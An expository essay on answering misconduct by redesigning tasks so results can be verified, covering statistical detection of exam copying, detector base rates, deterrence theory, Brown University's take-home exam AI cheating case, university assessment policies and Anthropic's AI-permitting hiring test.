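# Redesigning a task so that its result can be verified, instead of detecting misconduct

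## Two answers to misconduct: detection and redesign

Anyone who sets a task with rules has to decide what to do about rule-breakers. A university wants students to write their own essays, an employer wants applicants to take a test without help, and an engineer who lets an AI program act on its own wants it to do the job, not just appear to have done it. The two broad answers are detection and redesign. Detection means judging from evidence, during the act or after it, whether someone or something broke the rules. Redesign means changing the task or its setting so that success no longer depends on detecting rule-breaking.

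In spring 2012, an introductory science course at a leading American university tried both detection and redesign. Its 242 students took multiple-choice exams. At the third midterm, nearly every seat was full and a single teaching assistant kept watch. One student reported suspected cheating and another later said she had seen some, but nobody confessed when the professor asked. The professor then turned to the economists Levitt and Lin, who compared the answers of every pair of students in *Catching Cheating Students* (2015). Students who sat side by side shared 1.1 more wrong answers than expected, when the average pair shared 2.34. Neighbours were also about 62 times as likely as a random pair to be among the most suspicious 0.1% of pairs. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated.

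After this use of detection, the staff changed how they ran the final exam. Students picked their seats as usual, and the staff then moved them to random ones. Neighbours might have different versions of the paper, with the same questions in another order, and four proctors watched the room. Nearly all the signs of copying disappeared. The final combined redesign with more detection, since it also had extra proctors. Because all the changes came at once, nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

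Making a rule stricter or clearer does not redesign the task. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu criticise universities that respond to AI with "traffic light" schemes, which show students how much AI each assignment allows but leave the assignment unchanged. They define such measures as ones whose success depends "entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance" (quoted in a summary from Duke Kunshan University).

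### Why a good detector can still accuse the wrong people

Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, through a program that looks for AI-written text. The program catches 90% of the AI-written essays, which is 90 essays, and flags 2% of the 900 honest ones, which is 18. Those 18 are false positives, meaning honest cases that a detector flags as misconduct. So 90 of the teacher's 108 accusations would be right.

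Another teacher, whose students rarely use AI, runs the same program on 1,000 essays. If 1% of them are AI-written, the program catches 9 of those 10. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 honest essays, which is about 20. A flagged student in this class is therefore more likely to be innocent than guilty. The program is as good as before, but the base rate, the share of all cases that involve misconduct, is lower.

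| Base rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 98% |

In general, if b is the base rate, c the share of misconduct that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of accusations that are right is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). When b is small, honest cases so outnumber dishonest ones that even a low f makes a large share of accusations wrong. For nine in ten accusations to be right at a base rate of 1%, the program could flag only one of the 990 honest essays, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of its current rate.

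Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, does the same calculation for a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of essay. Its accusations are right 16% of the time at a base rate of 1%, and 95% of the time at a base rate of 50%. Much earlier, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that watches a network for break-ins, because break-ins are so rare among the events it monitors.

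Better detectors help only up to a limit, which Schnell explains with a standard result from statistical decision theory. Suppose human and AI essays are equally common, and a detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Its best strategy is to name the likelier source every time, which gives an average error of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if they produce each text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. As long as some texts could come from either source, even the best detector will make some errors. The same reasoning applies to any evidence that both honest and dishonest conduct can leave behind.

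Base rates are not always low. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector classed as primarily AI-written, although the programme forbade it. The detector flagged almost no essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT, so false positives can explain little of that figure. Most accusations would therefore be right, but the admissions office would have to accuse more than half of its applicants. After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process.

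### When misconduct pays

Detection is also supposed to discourage people from trying. The standard account of how it does so comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Write g for the gain from misconduct, p for the chance of being caught and punished, and F for the penalty. Someone who is caught ends up with g − F, and someone who is not ends up with g. For a person who is indifferent to risk, the average is p(g − F) + (1 − p)g, which simplifies to g − pF. If behaving honestly counts as zero, misconduct pays when

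g > p × F.

A student who values a better grade at 100, and would suffer a loss of 1,000 if punished, gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of punishment is below 10%. Detection raises that chance, while harsher penalties raise the loss. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and remarks that none of the prominent theories explained why. This calculation doesn't explain it either, since doubling the chance of punishment increases the expected loss by as much as doubling the penalty.

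The probability that a cheating student is punished, p, can be much lower than the detector's catch rate. In the class with a 1% base rate, the program catches 90% of AI-written essays, but about two in three flagged students are innocent, so a fair-minded teacher cannot punish anyone on a flag alone. If the teacher has no other evidence, p is close to zero. Punishing every flagged student would raise p, but it would also make honesty riskier. If honest students face the same penalty with probability q, the condition becomes g > (p − q) × F, so every false positive weakens the deterrent.

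Redesign can reduce the gain from misconduct. When a neighbour's exam has its questions in a different order, copying the answer to question 12 gains a student nothing, so it hardly matters how closely the proctors watch. Redesign can also remove the choice altogether. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026), a framework from a British policing think tank, describes measures that put a crime beyond the capacity of many would-be offenders, "such that they cease to become options at all". Becker's comparison of the gain with the expected punishment then no longer applies.

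### Four routes to a redesign

A redesign can take any of four routes.

- Remove the means. With a steering lock engaged, a thief who gets into a car still cannot steer it.
- Check the outcome, so that conduct does not matter. A customer who collects a new key tries it in the door, and has no need to know whether the locksmith cut it by hand or by machine, or got an apprentice to do it.
- Permit the conduct and measure something else. A mathematics teacher who cannot keep calculators out of homework can allow them, and set problems in which the hard part is deciding what to calculate.
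- Arrange the setting so that misconduct leaves clear evidence. The lid of a jam jar has a button that pops up once somebody has opened it.

Police manuals group these measures differently. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* puts steering locks and tamper-proof packaging under one heading, "target harden". But a lock obstructs a thief, while the button on a jar lid only shows the next customer that the jar has been opened. That is close to detection, and in Becker's terms it raises p. The difference is that the manufacturer chose the evidence in advance, picking a sign that honest handling almost never produces. The false-positive rate is therefore near zero, which makes a low base rate of tampering much less of a problem.

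Checking the outcome is attractive mainly where checking a result is much easier than producing it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but someone who is given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens enormously as the numbers grow, and a similar gap allows a computer to check a mathematical proof that was very hard to find. Another solver might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which gives 83 and 97 at once, and another might copy the answer from a friend, but the same multiplication confirms the answer in every case. An outcome check is a test of the finished result that gives the same verdict however the result was made.

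However, a check is only as good as the question. A request for "two whole numbers that multiply to give 8051" can be answered with 1 and 8051, which is correct but useless. The specification, meaning the exact statement of what a result must satisfy, should have required both numbers to be greater than 1. Anyone who wants the reward without the work will look for such gaps, and checking the multiplication more carefully will not close them.

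A redesign also depends on a trusted part, which is whatever must work correctly or behave honestly for the guarantee to hold. For 8051, this is a little arithmetic that anyone can repeat. In the science class, it included the staff who assigned the seats and kept the exam papers from leaking. Redesign therefore shifts trust more than it removes it, which is worthwhile when the new trusted part is smaller than the old one or easier to inspect. The guarantee in the science class was also incomplete. Levitt and Lin found a few randomly seated neighbours with suspiciously similar correct answers on the final, and thought that about four students might still have cheated.

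### When the process is the point

When the task is to factor 8051, only the result matters. A teacher who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War, however, wants to see what the student can do and does not need the text itself. Two students may hand in the same text when only one of them wrote it. An outcome check looks only at the text, so it gives both students the same verdict and cannot determine who wrote it.

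Schnell separates several questions that people often confuse. Attribution concerns what kind of source best explains a text, authentication concerns what connects the work to a particular person, and compliance concerns whether that person worked under the permitted conditions. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A student may undoubtedly have written an essay and still have used forbidden help, or may have used a permitted grammar tool and still be the author. Getting from "this resembles AI writing" to "this student broke the rules" takes several steps, and each requires evidence that the finished text does not contain.

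When the process matters, a redesigned task has to let someone observe it or provide new evidence of the ability that the result was meant to demonstrate. A teacher can watch the writing, keep the drafts, or ask the student to defend the argument against a new example. Schnell grants that these methods are fallible, since nerves and verbal fluency affect performance. But they provide evidence that the essay alone could not, and Schnell recommends responding to a weak experiment by designing a better one rather than by using a more confident classifier.

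The results of many tasks can be verified only in part. A customer who tries a new key in the door learns that it turns, but not whether the locksmith kept a copy, which matters a great deal for a bank and hardly at all for a garden shed. Sometimes the people who set a task have never decided what they wanted from it. Isley and colleagues found that the quality of university admissions essays rose after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and more modestly in substance. Whether this makes the essays less useful depends on whether the university was using them to judge applicants' unaided writing or to learn about their experience and plans. This is a question of validity, the degree to which an assessment measures the ability it is meant to measure. Isley and colleagues urge universities to work out what they want to learn from the essays before deciding how to treat AI.

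### Does misconduct simply move elsewhere?

An old objection to redesign is that people who want to misbehave will find another way. Criminologists call this displacement. They have studied it for decades as a possible effect of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce the opportunities for crime instead of changing the people who commit it. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) described the conventional view of the time that physical obstacles merely suppress an impulse to offend, which will come out on another occasion, perhaps in a worse form.

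The early evidence was mixed. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls what happened when England and Germany made steering locks compulsory. England required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones, which were still easy to steal. Germany required the same locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell at once and stayed down.

Germany brought in a helmet law for motorcyclists in 1980 and enforced it more strictly over the following years. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose by about 6,000, while bicycle thefts rose at first but ended lower than they began. According to Clarke, many thieves acted on impulse, and a rider without a helmet now stood out. In the United States, mobile phone cloning fraud cost as much as $800 million in a year at its height in 1996. Phone companies modified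 their systems and the cloning stopped, with no sign that fraudsters had switched to the next most common method, opening accounts under a false identity.

The broadest evidence comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a review of 102 evaluations of situational measures. They found that displacement was the exception and, when it did occur, was smaller on average than the gains. According to Clarke's account of the review, 68 of the 102 studies found no displacement, and 39 found that crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure covered. Clarke helped found the approach, so he is not a neutral source. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also promotes it, but acknowledges that many of the studies had designs too weak to support a confident conclusion, and that most did not allow anyone to compare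 the displacement with the gains. The Center advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

Researchers also know much more about crime that moves to the next street than about offenders who change their methods. A student who can no longer copy from a neighbour may try a hidden phone, and in exams or on computers this kind of switch is the more likely problem. The review gives some reason to doubt that displacement will cancel out a good redesign. It does not show that a determined cheat will give up, and the English steering locks illustrate the risk of securing one way in while leaving another open.

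### What detection does better

One advantage of detection is that it can deter misconduct. The Police Foundation lists closed-circuit cameras and visible patrols, especially where crime is concentrated, among the ways to prevent crime that have the strongest evidence. It adds that cameras and security guards depend on a justice system that acts on what they find, a condition that follows from Becker's inequality. If shoplifters believe they will face no consequences, a camera loses much of its effect.

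Redesigning a task also usually burdens everyone, including honest people, each time the task is done. A teacher could learn a great deal by interviewing every student about every essay, but few teachers have the time. Where misconduct does limited harm, or where the task cannot change without losing its point, an imperfect detector and a careful follow-up may be the better choice. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment (2026)* accepts that no detector is perfect, but recommends training and responsible use over outright bans, along with changes to the design of assessments so that nobody has to rely on a detector's output alone.

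Detection can also show whether a redesign is necessary. The public policy programme had a ban and asked applicants to sign an attestation, but it did not run a detector on their essays. Outside researchers used one to produce the 56% figure. Such an estimate can be useful even if the detector misjudges a fair number of essays, because it is not used to accuse individual applicants.

Only detection shows who misbehaved. The statistical comparison identified the students who had copied on the midterm, which random seats and two versions of the final exam did not do. According to Money Talks News' *How Economists Caught Cheating College Students*, the professor withheld the grades of the 12 most suspicious students until the next semester. Four confessed. The other eight neither confessed nor complained, so the case against them rested on the statistics.

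## Exams moved under supervision

In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano let his students at Brown University take an exam at home, which he had not done in nearly two decades of teaching the course. A gunman had killed two Brown students and wounded nine others the previous December, and many students were afraid to sit in a classroom. The course, on welfare economics and social choice theory, is mathematically demanding and had rarely attracted more than 30 students, but this time 86 enrolled. Serrano attributes the increase to his plan to give both the midterm and the final as take-home exams, according to eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (2026).

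The midterm, on 5 March, was closed-book but had no time limit. Students signed an academic integrity pledge, and Serrano set harder questions than usual because they would have more time to think. Midterm averages in earlier years had ranged from 65 to 80. The average on this midterm was 96, and 40 of the 86 students scored a perfect 100, as Gioino reported in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (2026).

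Serrano and his graders put the questions through ChatGPT. One question has a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT produced a convoluted proof by contradiction, and dozens of students had used the same argument. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) also reports that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions. Some of them may therefore have copied from each other as well as from an AI.

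Serrano told the class what he had found and moved the final to a classroom. If the scores did not roughly match those of the midterm, only the final would count. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The other 59 took the three-hour exam and averaged 48.6, the lowest average on a final in the course's history. The law professor Matthew Sag notes in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* that nineteen of them failed, even though Serrano lowered the pass mark.

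### How much of the fall was cheating?

The average fell by 47 points, but that figure does not measure the effect of cheating. The two exams had different questions, and nobody has shown that they were equally hard. Students had unlimited time for the first and three hours for the second. Some may still have been afraid of the classroom, which was why Serrano had allowed a take-home exam. Students who let ChatGPT do their work may also have learned less, which would have lowered their scores on the final.

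Averages from supervised midterms in other years give a rough baseline. The take-home midterm average was 16 to 31 points higher, even though the exam was harder. Unlimited time could explain some of that increase, but hardly 40 perfect scores. The supervised final averaged 16 to 31 points below the baseline, which cheating in March does not directly explain. The final may have been harder than a midterm. Enrolment had also nearly tripled, and students who chose the course for its take-home exams were probably less prepared than the usual 30.

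Even if all 27 missing students had taken the final and scored 100, the class average would have been (59 × 48.6 + 27 × 100) / 86, or about 65, which is still 31 points below the midterm. They would probably have lowered the average. Students who had earned a perfect midterm score honestly had the least to fear from a second exam, but according to Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, 22 of the 27 had scored 100 on the midterm. This means that 55% of the perfect scorers left, compared with 11% of everyone else.

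Brown also had no control group. To isolate the effect of supervision, a teacher would have to give everyone the same exam and decide at random who took it at home. Two larger studies come somewhat closer to a proper comparison. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes one that followed more than 26,000 Chinese school students for 30 months. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%, while their homework time had dropped from 64 minutes to 45.

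The other study, by Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, covers more than 500,000 grades at a large university in Texas. In courses with writing and coding tasks that AI could do, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. According to a summary on the blog AI in Higher Ed (2026), the rise came from homework, and in-person exams did not show as large a rise. Neither study measures cheating, since some students may have had permission to use AI. Both suggest that unsupervised grades have become a less accurate measure of what students can do alone.

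The most direct evidence from Brown came in November 2026, when The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026) reported that 53 of the 86 students had admitted using AI. Serrano had voided the midterm so that no one would get a zero for confessing. He also gave the final more weight and required an essay on the role of university education. Students had little to gain from a false confession, and some who had cheated probably still kept quiet, so 53 is more likely too low than too high. In June, *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026) had reported Serrano's own estimate of at least 50.

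### From suspecting a class to accusing a student

Serrano called the evidence of fraud "overwhelming", and for the class as a whole it was, but the score distributions could not show which students had cheated. According to Inside Higher Ed, excerpted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), Serrano sent his data to Brown's academic code committee in May and heard nothing. After he went public in late June, the committee asked for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with copies of their exams. A university spokesman said that Serrano had not supplied the details the committee needed.

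Serrano found the request ridiculous, but it follows from how disciplinary cases work, because a student who faces a penalty is entitled to answer the evidence in their own case. That procedure suits a handful of cases. Serrano told The Korea Daily that when more than half of a large class is under suspicion, it becomes nearly impossible to prove every case. Moving the final let him grade students on work that he had reason to believe was theirs, without deciding who had cheated in March.

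Voiding the midterm also protected students who had been honest. Sag points to one whose two scores were fairly close, and who would have had the worst midterm mark in the class if it had counted. When most of the class has a near-perfect score, an honest 75 looks like a failing grade. Many economics courses at Brown give A grades to a fixed share of students, so one student's inflated score can lower another's grade.

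Serrano now recommends that every course include at least one supervised exam without AI, as a baseline for each student. He also suggests comparing scores across exams and treating a gap of 20 points or more as a warning sign. This comparison is a form of detection and needs care. At Brown, most students lost 30 to 50 points between the midterm and the final, so the rule would have flagged nearly everyone, including anyone who just found the final harder. A teacher could subtract the average drop first, but when most of the class has cheated, that average also reflects cheating.

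His other advice is to remove immediate punishment so that students will confess. That helped to find out what had happened, but as a standing policy it would weaken deterrence, because students would learn that they could cheat and confess later with little punishment. Weaker deterrence matters less once the exam has moved into a classroom, where preventing cheating no longer depends mainly on the fear of punishment.

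### What AI-text detectors can do now

Software that detects AI-written prose would have been of limited use with Serrano's mathematical proofs. But many other courses rely on essays, and a detector might seem to let them keep the old assignment.

Human markers can't be relied on to spot AI-written exam answers. *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at UK university* (Scarfe et al., 2024) reports a test at the University of Reading in which markers missed almost all the AI-written answers and tended to give them higher grades than real students' answers. AI has improved a great deal since then, so markers can no longer spot its work by its mistakes. Sag recounts that ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four law exams in January 2023. A later OpenAI model, o3, earned mostly A grades on eight exams at Maryland, and a follow-up in 2026 found that performance had levelled off in the A range.

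Detection software got its bad reputation largely in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its detector because of low accuracy and an evaluation of 14 tools, which Sag quotes, found them "neither accurate nor reliable". Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford also found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

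Those results describe tools that are now several generations old. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on a large set of human and AI passages. The best commercial detector had false positive and false negative rates close to zero on medium and long passages, while the open-source one did far worse. The commercial detector in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues also flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT.

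Even so, *Making AI work for students* (2026), from England's university regulator, the Office for Students, concludes that detection tools do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. This is largely compatible with good results from the best tool on long passages, because those results do not show that the tool a university has bought works on short answers, edited drafts and text that mixes human and AI writing. If few students submit AI writing, even a small error rate can also mean that much of the flagged work contains none. And a student can ask an AI for an argument, then write it up in their own words. A detector would correctly find no AI writing, although the student might not have been able to produce the argument alone.

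Sag accepts that a teacher can learn something about a cohort from detectors, but says he would rather toss a coin than use one to judge a single piece of work. The coin comparison is too harsh on the best current tools. His point about cohorts fits Brown well, where the evidence was strong about the class but much weaker about any one student.

### New rules and new tasks

Corbin, Dawson and Liu use the term "discursive changes" for traffic-light schemes, bans and declarations of honesty, because these alter only what teachers tell students about a task. A structural change alters the task itself, or the conditions in which students do it.

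Brown's midterm and final illustrate the difference. Students took the closed-book midterm in their own rooms, where nothing prevented them from using outside help. When Serrano told the class what he had found, he reminded them that they had all signed the honour code. "Sadly, that's the value of your signature," he said. The final also forbade outside help, but students took it in a room where using it was difficult and someone could see them try.

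Serrano also recommends that some exams allow AI within clearly defined boundaries. If students take such an exam at home, the boundaries are as unenforceable as the ban was. A student who may ask an AI to explain a theorem, but not to prove it, can get the proof with one more question.

The University of Sydney, where Liu works, has built its assessment policy around this problem. It divides assessments into two kinds, often called lanes. In secured assessments, which usually take place in person under supervision, the university can control whether students use AI and check that they have learned what the course requires. In open assessments, it lacks this control, and students may use AI. Teachers can advise students on how to use it well, but they do not forbid it because they could not enforce a ban.

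Secured assessments remove the means of misconduct. Open assessments allow help that would otherwise count as misconduct, so they give no assurance of what students can do unaided. That is acceptable if the secured assessments cover the abilities that matter, but a combined grade can hide a failure in the secured part. A student who scores 95 on open coursework and 45 in a supervised exam averages 70 if the two count equally. A university can address this by requiring students to pass the secured part separately, or by giving it most of the weight, as Serrano did when he made the final worth 80% of the grade.

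### Three responses from institutions

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with students around the world, stopped offering most of its exams remotely in March 2026. It had introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and kept them afterwards. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that methods of cheating were developing faster than the safeguards against them. Candidates can still apply to sit an exam remotely in exceptional circumstances.

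ACCA's remote exams were already supervised. In such exams, software typically locks the candidate's computer to the exam while a proctor watches through a webcam. But the candidate controls the room, and a phone or another person can be just outside the camera's view. At a test centre, staff with no stake in the candidate's result control the room, the desk and often the computer. The exam still relies on trust, but in the staff instead of the candidate.

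Since 1893, Princeton students had taken their in-person exams without a proctor, under an honour code that students had petitioned for. In May 2026 the faculty voted to require proctors in every exam room from 1 July. Wilkins (2026), in *Pumpkin Eaters*, attributes the change to a surge in cheating made possible by AI. Svrluga reports that Stanford, which also has an honour code, began to allow proctored exams the same year.

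Princeton's proctors watch for cheating and can report what they see, but someone else decides whether a student broke the rules. In Becker's terms, a proctor raises the chance of punishment but does not reduce the gain from cheating. The old code relied on students to report one another, so the reform mainly adds a more dependable observer. This kind of supervision is partly a way to make detection work. A glimpse of a phone on a student's lap is much better evidence of cheating than an unusually good essay, because honest students have little reason to have a phone there.

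The third response is a national study by the Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. Between June and September 2026, they spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions, mainly in England, and they published the results that November. They found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the assessments are supposed to test. Students were also often unsure what their university allowed, and universities usually could not tell for certain whether a student had followed the policy.

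Some institutions have responded with more closed-book exams, presentations and other work in controlled settings. The Office for Students says that secure approaches designed to prevent AI use "will often be the most effective", because they give high confidence that the work is the student's own. It also supports assessments that incorporate AI, as long as careful design keeps them valid. This combination is close to Sydney's division, although the report lets each institution decide the balance. Since the report's findings rest on conversations and earlier literature, they are better evidence of how universities are responding than of which responses work.

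Brown itself has moved less decisively. A university committee on generative AI, which published its first report in the summer of 2026, advised faculty to "de-emphasize punishment" and avoid highly restrictive rules on AI. It reasoned that nobody can establish with complete accuracy whether a student has used AI. That is a good argument against relying on bans, but it leaves open what a grade from an unsupervised exam is supposed to mean.

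### Phones and glasses in the exam room

Students can still use AI in a supervised exam room. Svrluga describes calculators with built-in cameras and generative AI, and glasses that can supply answers without the teacher noticing. Why Evolution Is True includes a professor's account of a simpler method, in which some students who had to hand over their phones brought a second one and used it during a toilet break.

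Schools can ban personal calculators, lend out plain ones, and check glasses at the door. For exams that students type, Sag recommends software that cuts off a laptop's internet access, but this has no effect on a second device in a pocket. Staff can also accompany students to the toilet, which costs more and is unpleasant for everyone. With all these measures, the exam still depends on how alert the supervisors are, and cameras will be harder to notice as they shrink.

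Cheating is still harder in a supervised room than at home. At home, a student can photograph every question, try several AI models and spend the afternoon polishing the result, at almost no risk. In the room, a student has to buy a device, hide it and use it within three hours under observation. Criminologists' evidence on displacement gives some reason to expect that many will not bother. At Brown, 22 students with perfect scores left the course or stayed away from the final, although they could have tried to smuggle in a phone. But a few determined students will still try to cheat, and the results at Brown cannot show how many of the 59 students in the room had help.

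### What supervised exams measure badly

A more basic objection is that exams test the wrong things. An article in Times Higher Education argues that handwritten exams reward fast recall and structured writing under pressure. If a course is meant to teach students to use digital tools to organise information, an exam without those tools can't test that skill. Students also can't plan a research project, run into difficulties and revise their argument in three hours.

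Sag replies that the take-home alternative has lost its value. He is certain that, with 24 hours and the course materials, he could use AI to do very well in any standard law exam while learning almost nothing. A take-home paper once tested a broader range of skills than an exam, but now it tests an unknown mixture of the student's ability and the software's. He concedes that he has no easy answer for legal writing, seminars or practical courses, where a supervised exam would verify who did the work but would also change the kind of work students do.

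Timed exams also create fairness problems. Sag, who is dyslexic and has ADHD, reports that a third of the students in one of his classes had extra time because of a disability or medical condition, usually 50% more and occasionally double. He doubts that extra time helps only those who need it. One student with double time told him that without a word limit he would have written 6,000 words, reproducing his notes to make sure he covered every issue. Typing speed also distorts the results. Sag cites a study in which law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute.

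Sag's remedy is a strict word limit in a supervised, closed-book exam. At those speeds, typing 1,500 words takes the slowest student about 71 minutes and the fastest about 14. In a three-hour exam, that leaves the slowest typist nearly two hours to read and think, and the fastest almost an hour more, so the advantage of typing fast shrinks but doesn't disappear. The limit also makes students choose which points matter, a skill he considers more useful for a lawyer than typing quickly.

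Candidates who live far from a test centre, care for a relative or have a condition that makes travel difficult may lose access to a qualification when remote exams end. ACCA's exceptions are one answer, and small local centres or supervisors who visit candidates are others. All of these arrangements need supervision too. Sag has heard from students that others boasted of using AI while taking exams alone in private rooms, which universities provide for some disabled students. He stresses that this is hearsay. If it is true, rooms meant to make the exam fair have also allowed the AI use that the exam was supposed to prevent.

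Oral exams avoid some of these difficulties. A teacher can ask why a student chose one method over another, and a student who does not understand the work will struggle to answer. According to Fortune (2026), the University of Pennsylvania is among a small but growing number of universities that run workshops for staff on oral exams. The main obstacle is time. Twenty minutes with each of Serrano's 86 students would take nearly 29 hours, not counting time spent discussing the marks, compared with three hours for a written exam. For a seminar of 12, the same interviews would take four hours, about as long as marking a set of essays.

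### Paired tasks and ungraded homework

Universities can combine essays and exams by using assessment twins, two linked tasks that test the same learning in different formats so that one can make up for the weaknesses of the other. A student might write a long essay at home and answer questions about it in person a few days later. A teacher at Pennsylvania named Hammer already does something similar. She forbids AI in written assignments and tells students that she cannot enforce the ban, but they must defend their papers face to face. She says this is likely to be "a very stressful situation" for anyone who has not written their own paper. Her stated aim is more to protect students' skills and creativity than to catch cheats.

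Teachers can use an essay paired with a supervised task in two ways. If they compare the two marks and investigate large gaps, the second task serves as a detector and can produce false positives, since some people write well and speak badly. If students must instead show the required ability in the supervised task, they don't have to explain a gap and nobody has to accuse them. They can then use the essay to attempt something longer and more ambitious. Teachers still have to prepare and mark two assessments, so pairing suits the most important pieces of work better than weekly exercises.

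Several teachers have reduced the reward for cheating on weekly exercises. Serrano will not count homework towards the final grade. His colleague Bobby Pakzad-Hurson lowered the weight of homework after noticing perfect homework alongside poor test results. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at Berkeley, gives credit for completing homework, whether or not the answers are right. His students therefore get no extra credit for submitting an AI's correct answers instead of their own mistakes, and he can use those mistakes to see what he needs to explain again.

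Students can still get completion credit by having an AI fill in the page in two minutes. Sylvia Kuo, who also teaches economics at Brown, grades homework on effort, yet The Brown Daily Herald reports that she sees odd answers in terminology her course does not use. Her students' exam scores have fallen over the past year, although the exams' content has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She suspects that students are no longer doing the thinking that would prepare them.

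Removing the credit altogether takes away the remaining gain from cheating, although some students may not bother to take a test that does not count. Friedman argues in *AI and Exams* that ungraded tests are still worth giving, because they show students how much they have misunderstood and show the teacher what to cover again. He writes that economics students are especially prone to overestimate what they know, since words such as "competition" and "efficiency" already seem familiar. If Serrano's take-home midterm in March had been ungraded, he might have learned what his students did not understand while there was still time to teach it.

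## A hiring test that permits AI

Since early 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has given applicants for one engineering job a take-home test that permits AI. This is an exception. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company tells them otherwise.

The job is performance engineering, which means making programs run faster on particular chips. In late 2023 Anthropic was buying chips faster than it could hire people to program them. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, appealed for applicants on Twitter and heard from more promising candidates than the staff had time to interview, so he spent two weeks designing a test. He published the test's history in January 2026, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. By then more than 1,000 candidates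 had completed the test, and dozens of them worked at Anthropic.

### Speeding up code for a simulated chip

Candidates receive a slow but working program and a simulator of an imaginary chip that resembles those used to train AI. They rewrite the program so that the chip finishes the same calculation in fewer clock cycles, the basic units of time in which a chip works. The score is the number of cycles the program takes.

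The program follows many inputs down a branching tree, and the starter code handles them one step at a time. The chip can do far more in each cycle, and a good solution keeps every part of it busy. The chip can run several instructions at once if the programmer packs them together, and it can apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. The programmer also has to decide what to keep in a small, fast memory.

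The starter code for the original test took 147,734 cycles, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. In the version that Anthropic later released publicly, the program runs 256 inputs through 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps. At 147,734 cycles, each step takes about 36 cycles. A solution that takes 1,790 cycles in total averages less than half a cycle per step, which is possible only because the chip works on many steps at once.

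The original time limit was four hours. Hume expected AI to have more trouble finishing a long problem than a short one, so candidates could use AI as they would at work and still have to show their own skill. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made the task deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish everything.

The test seemed to predict who would do well. One person from the Twitter group scored far above the rest, and soon after joining found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with few credentials besides a good score. Hume, who designed the test, chose these examples and does not report how well scores predicted later performance across everyone hired.

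### Why people have to beat the AI

Because the test permits AI, Anthropic does not need to look for signs that Claude wrote the code. The cycle count checks the outcome, but Anthropic wants to hire the person and has no use for the program, so the score has to reflect something the person contributed. Any candidate can submit a solution produced entirely by an AI. The AI's unaided score is therefore the floor, and the test can separate candidates only by how far they score above it.

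A better model can make a hiring test that permits AI less useful for distinguishing candidates. Suppose AI alone scores 80, and candidates working with AI score from 80 for the weakest to 95 for the strongest. The employer has a 15-point range for comparing them. Then a new model scores 94 alone. Candidates who used to score 82 and 90 can now both submit the model's answer and get 94, while the best candidate gets 95. The useful range has shrunk to one point, and a lucky guess or a wasted half hour could easily change a score by more than that.

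The best candidate can also use the new model and might score 99 with it, which would leave five points to distinguish candidates. A stronger model spoils the test only if people cannot add much to its work in the time available. The University of Sydney can accept this in its open assessments, which it backs with supervised ones, but an employer that relies on a take-home test to choose whom to interview needs good candidates to score higher than the model does alone.

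The test also allows help only from AI. Candidates take it unsupervised, and one who gets a more skilled friend to do it is still cheating.

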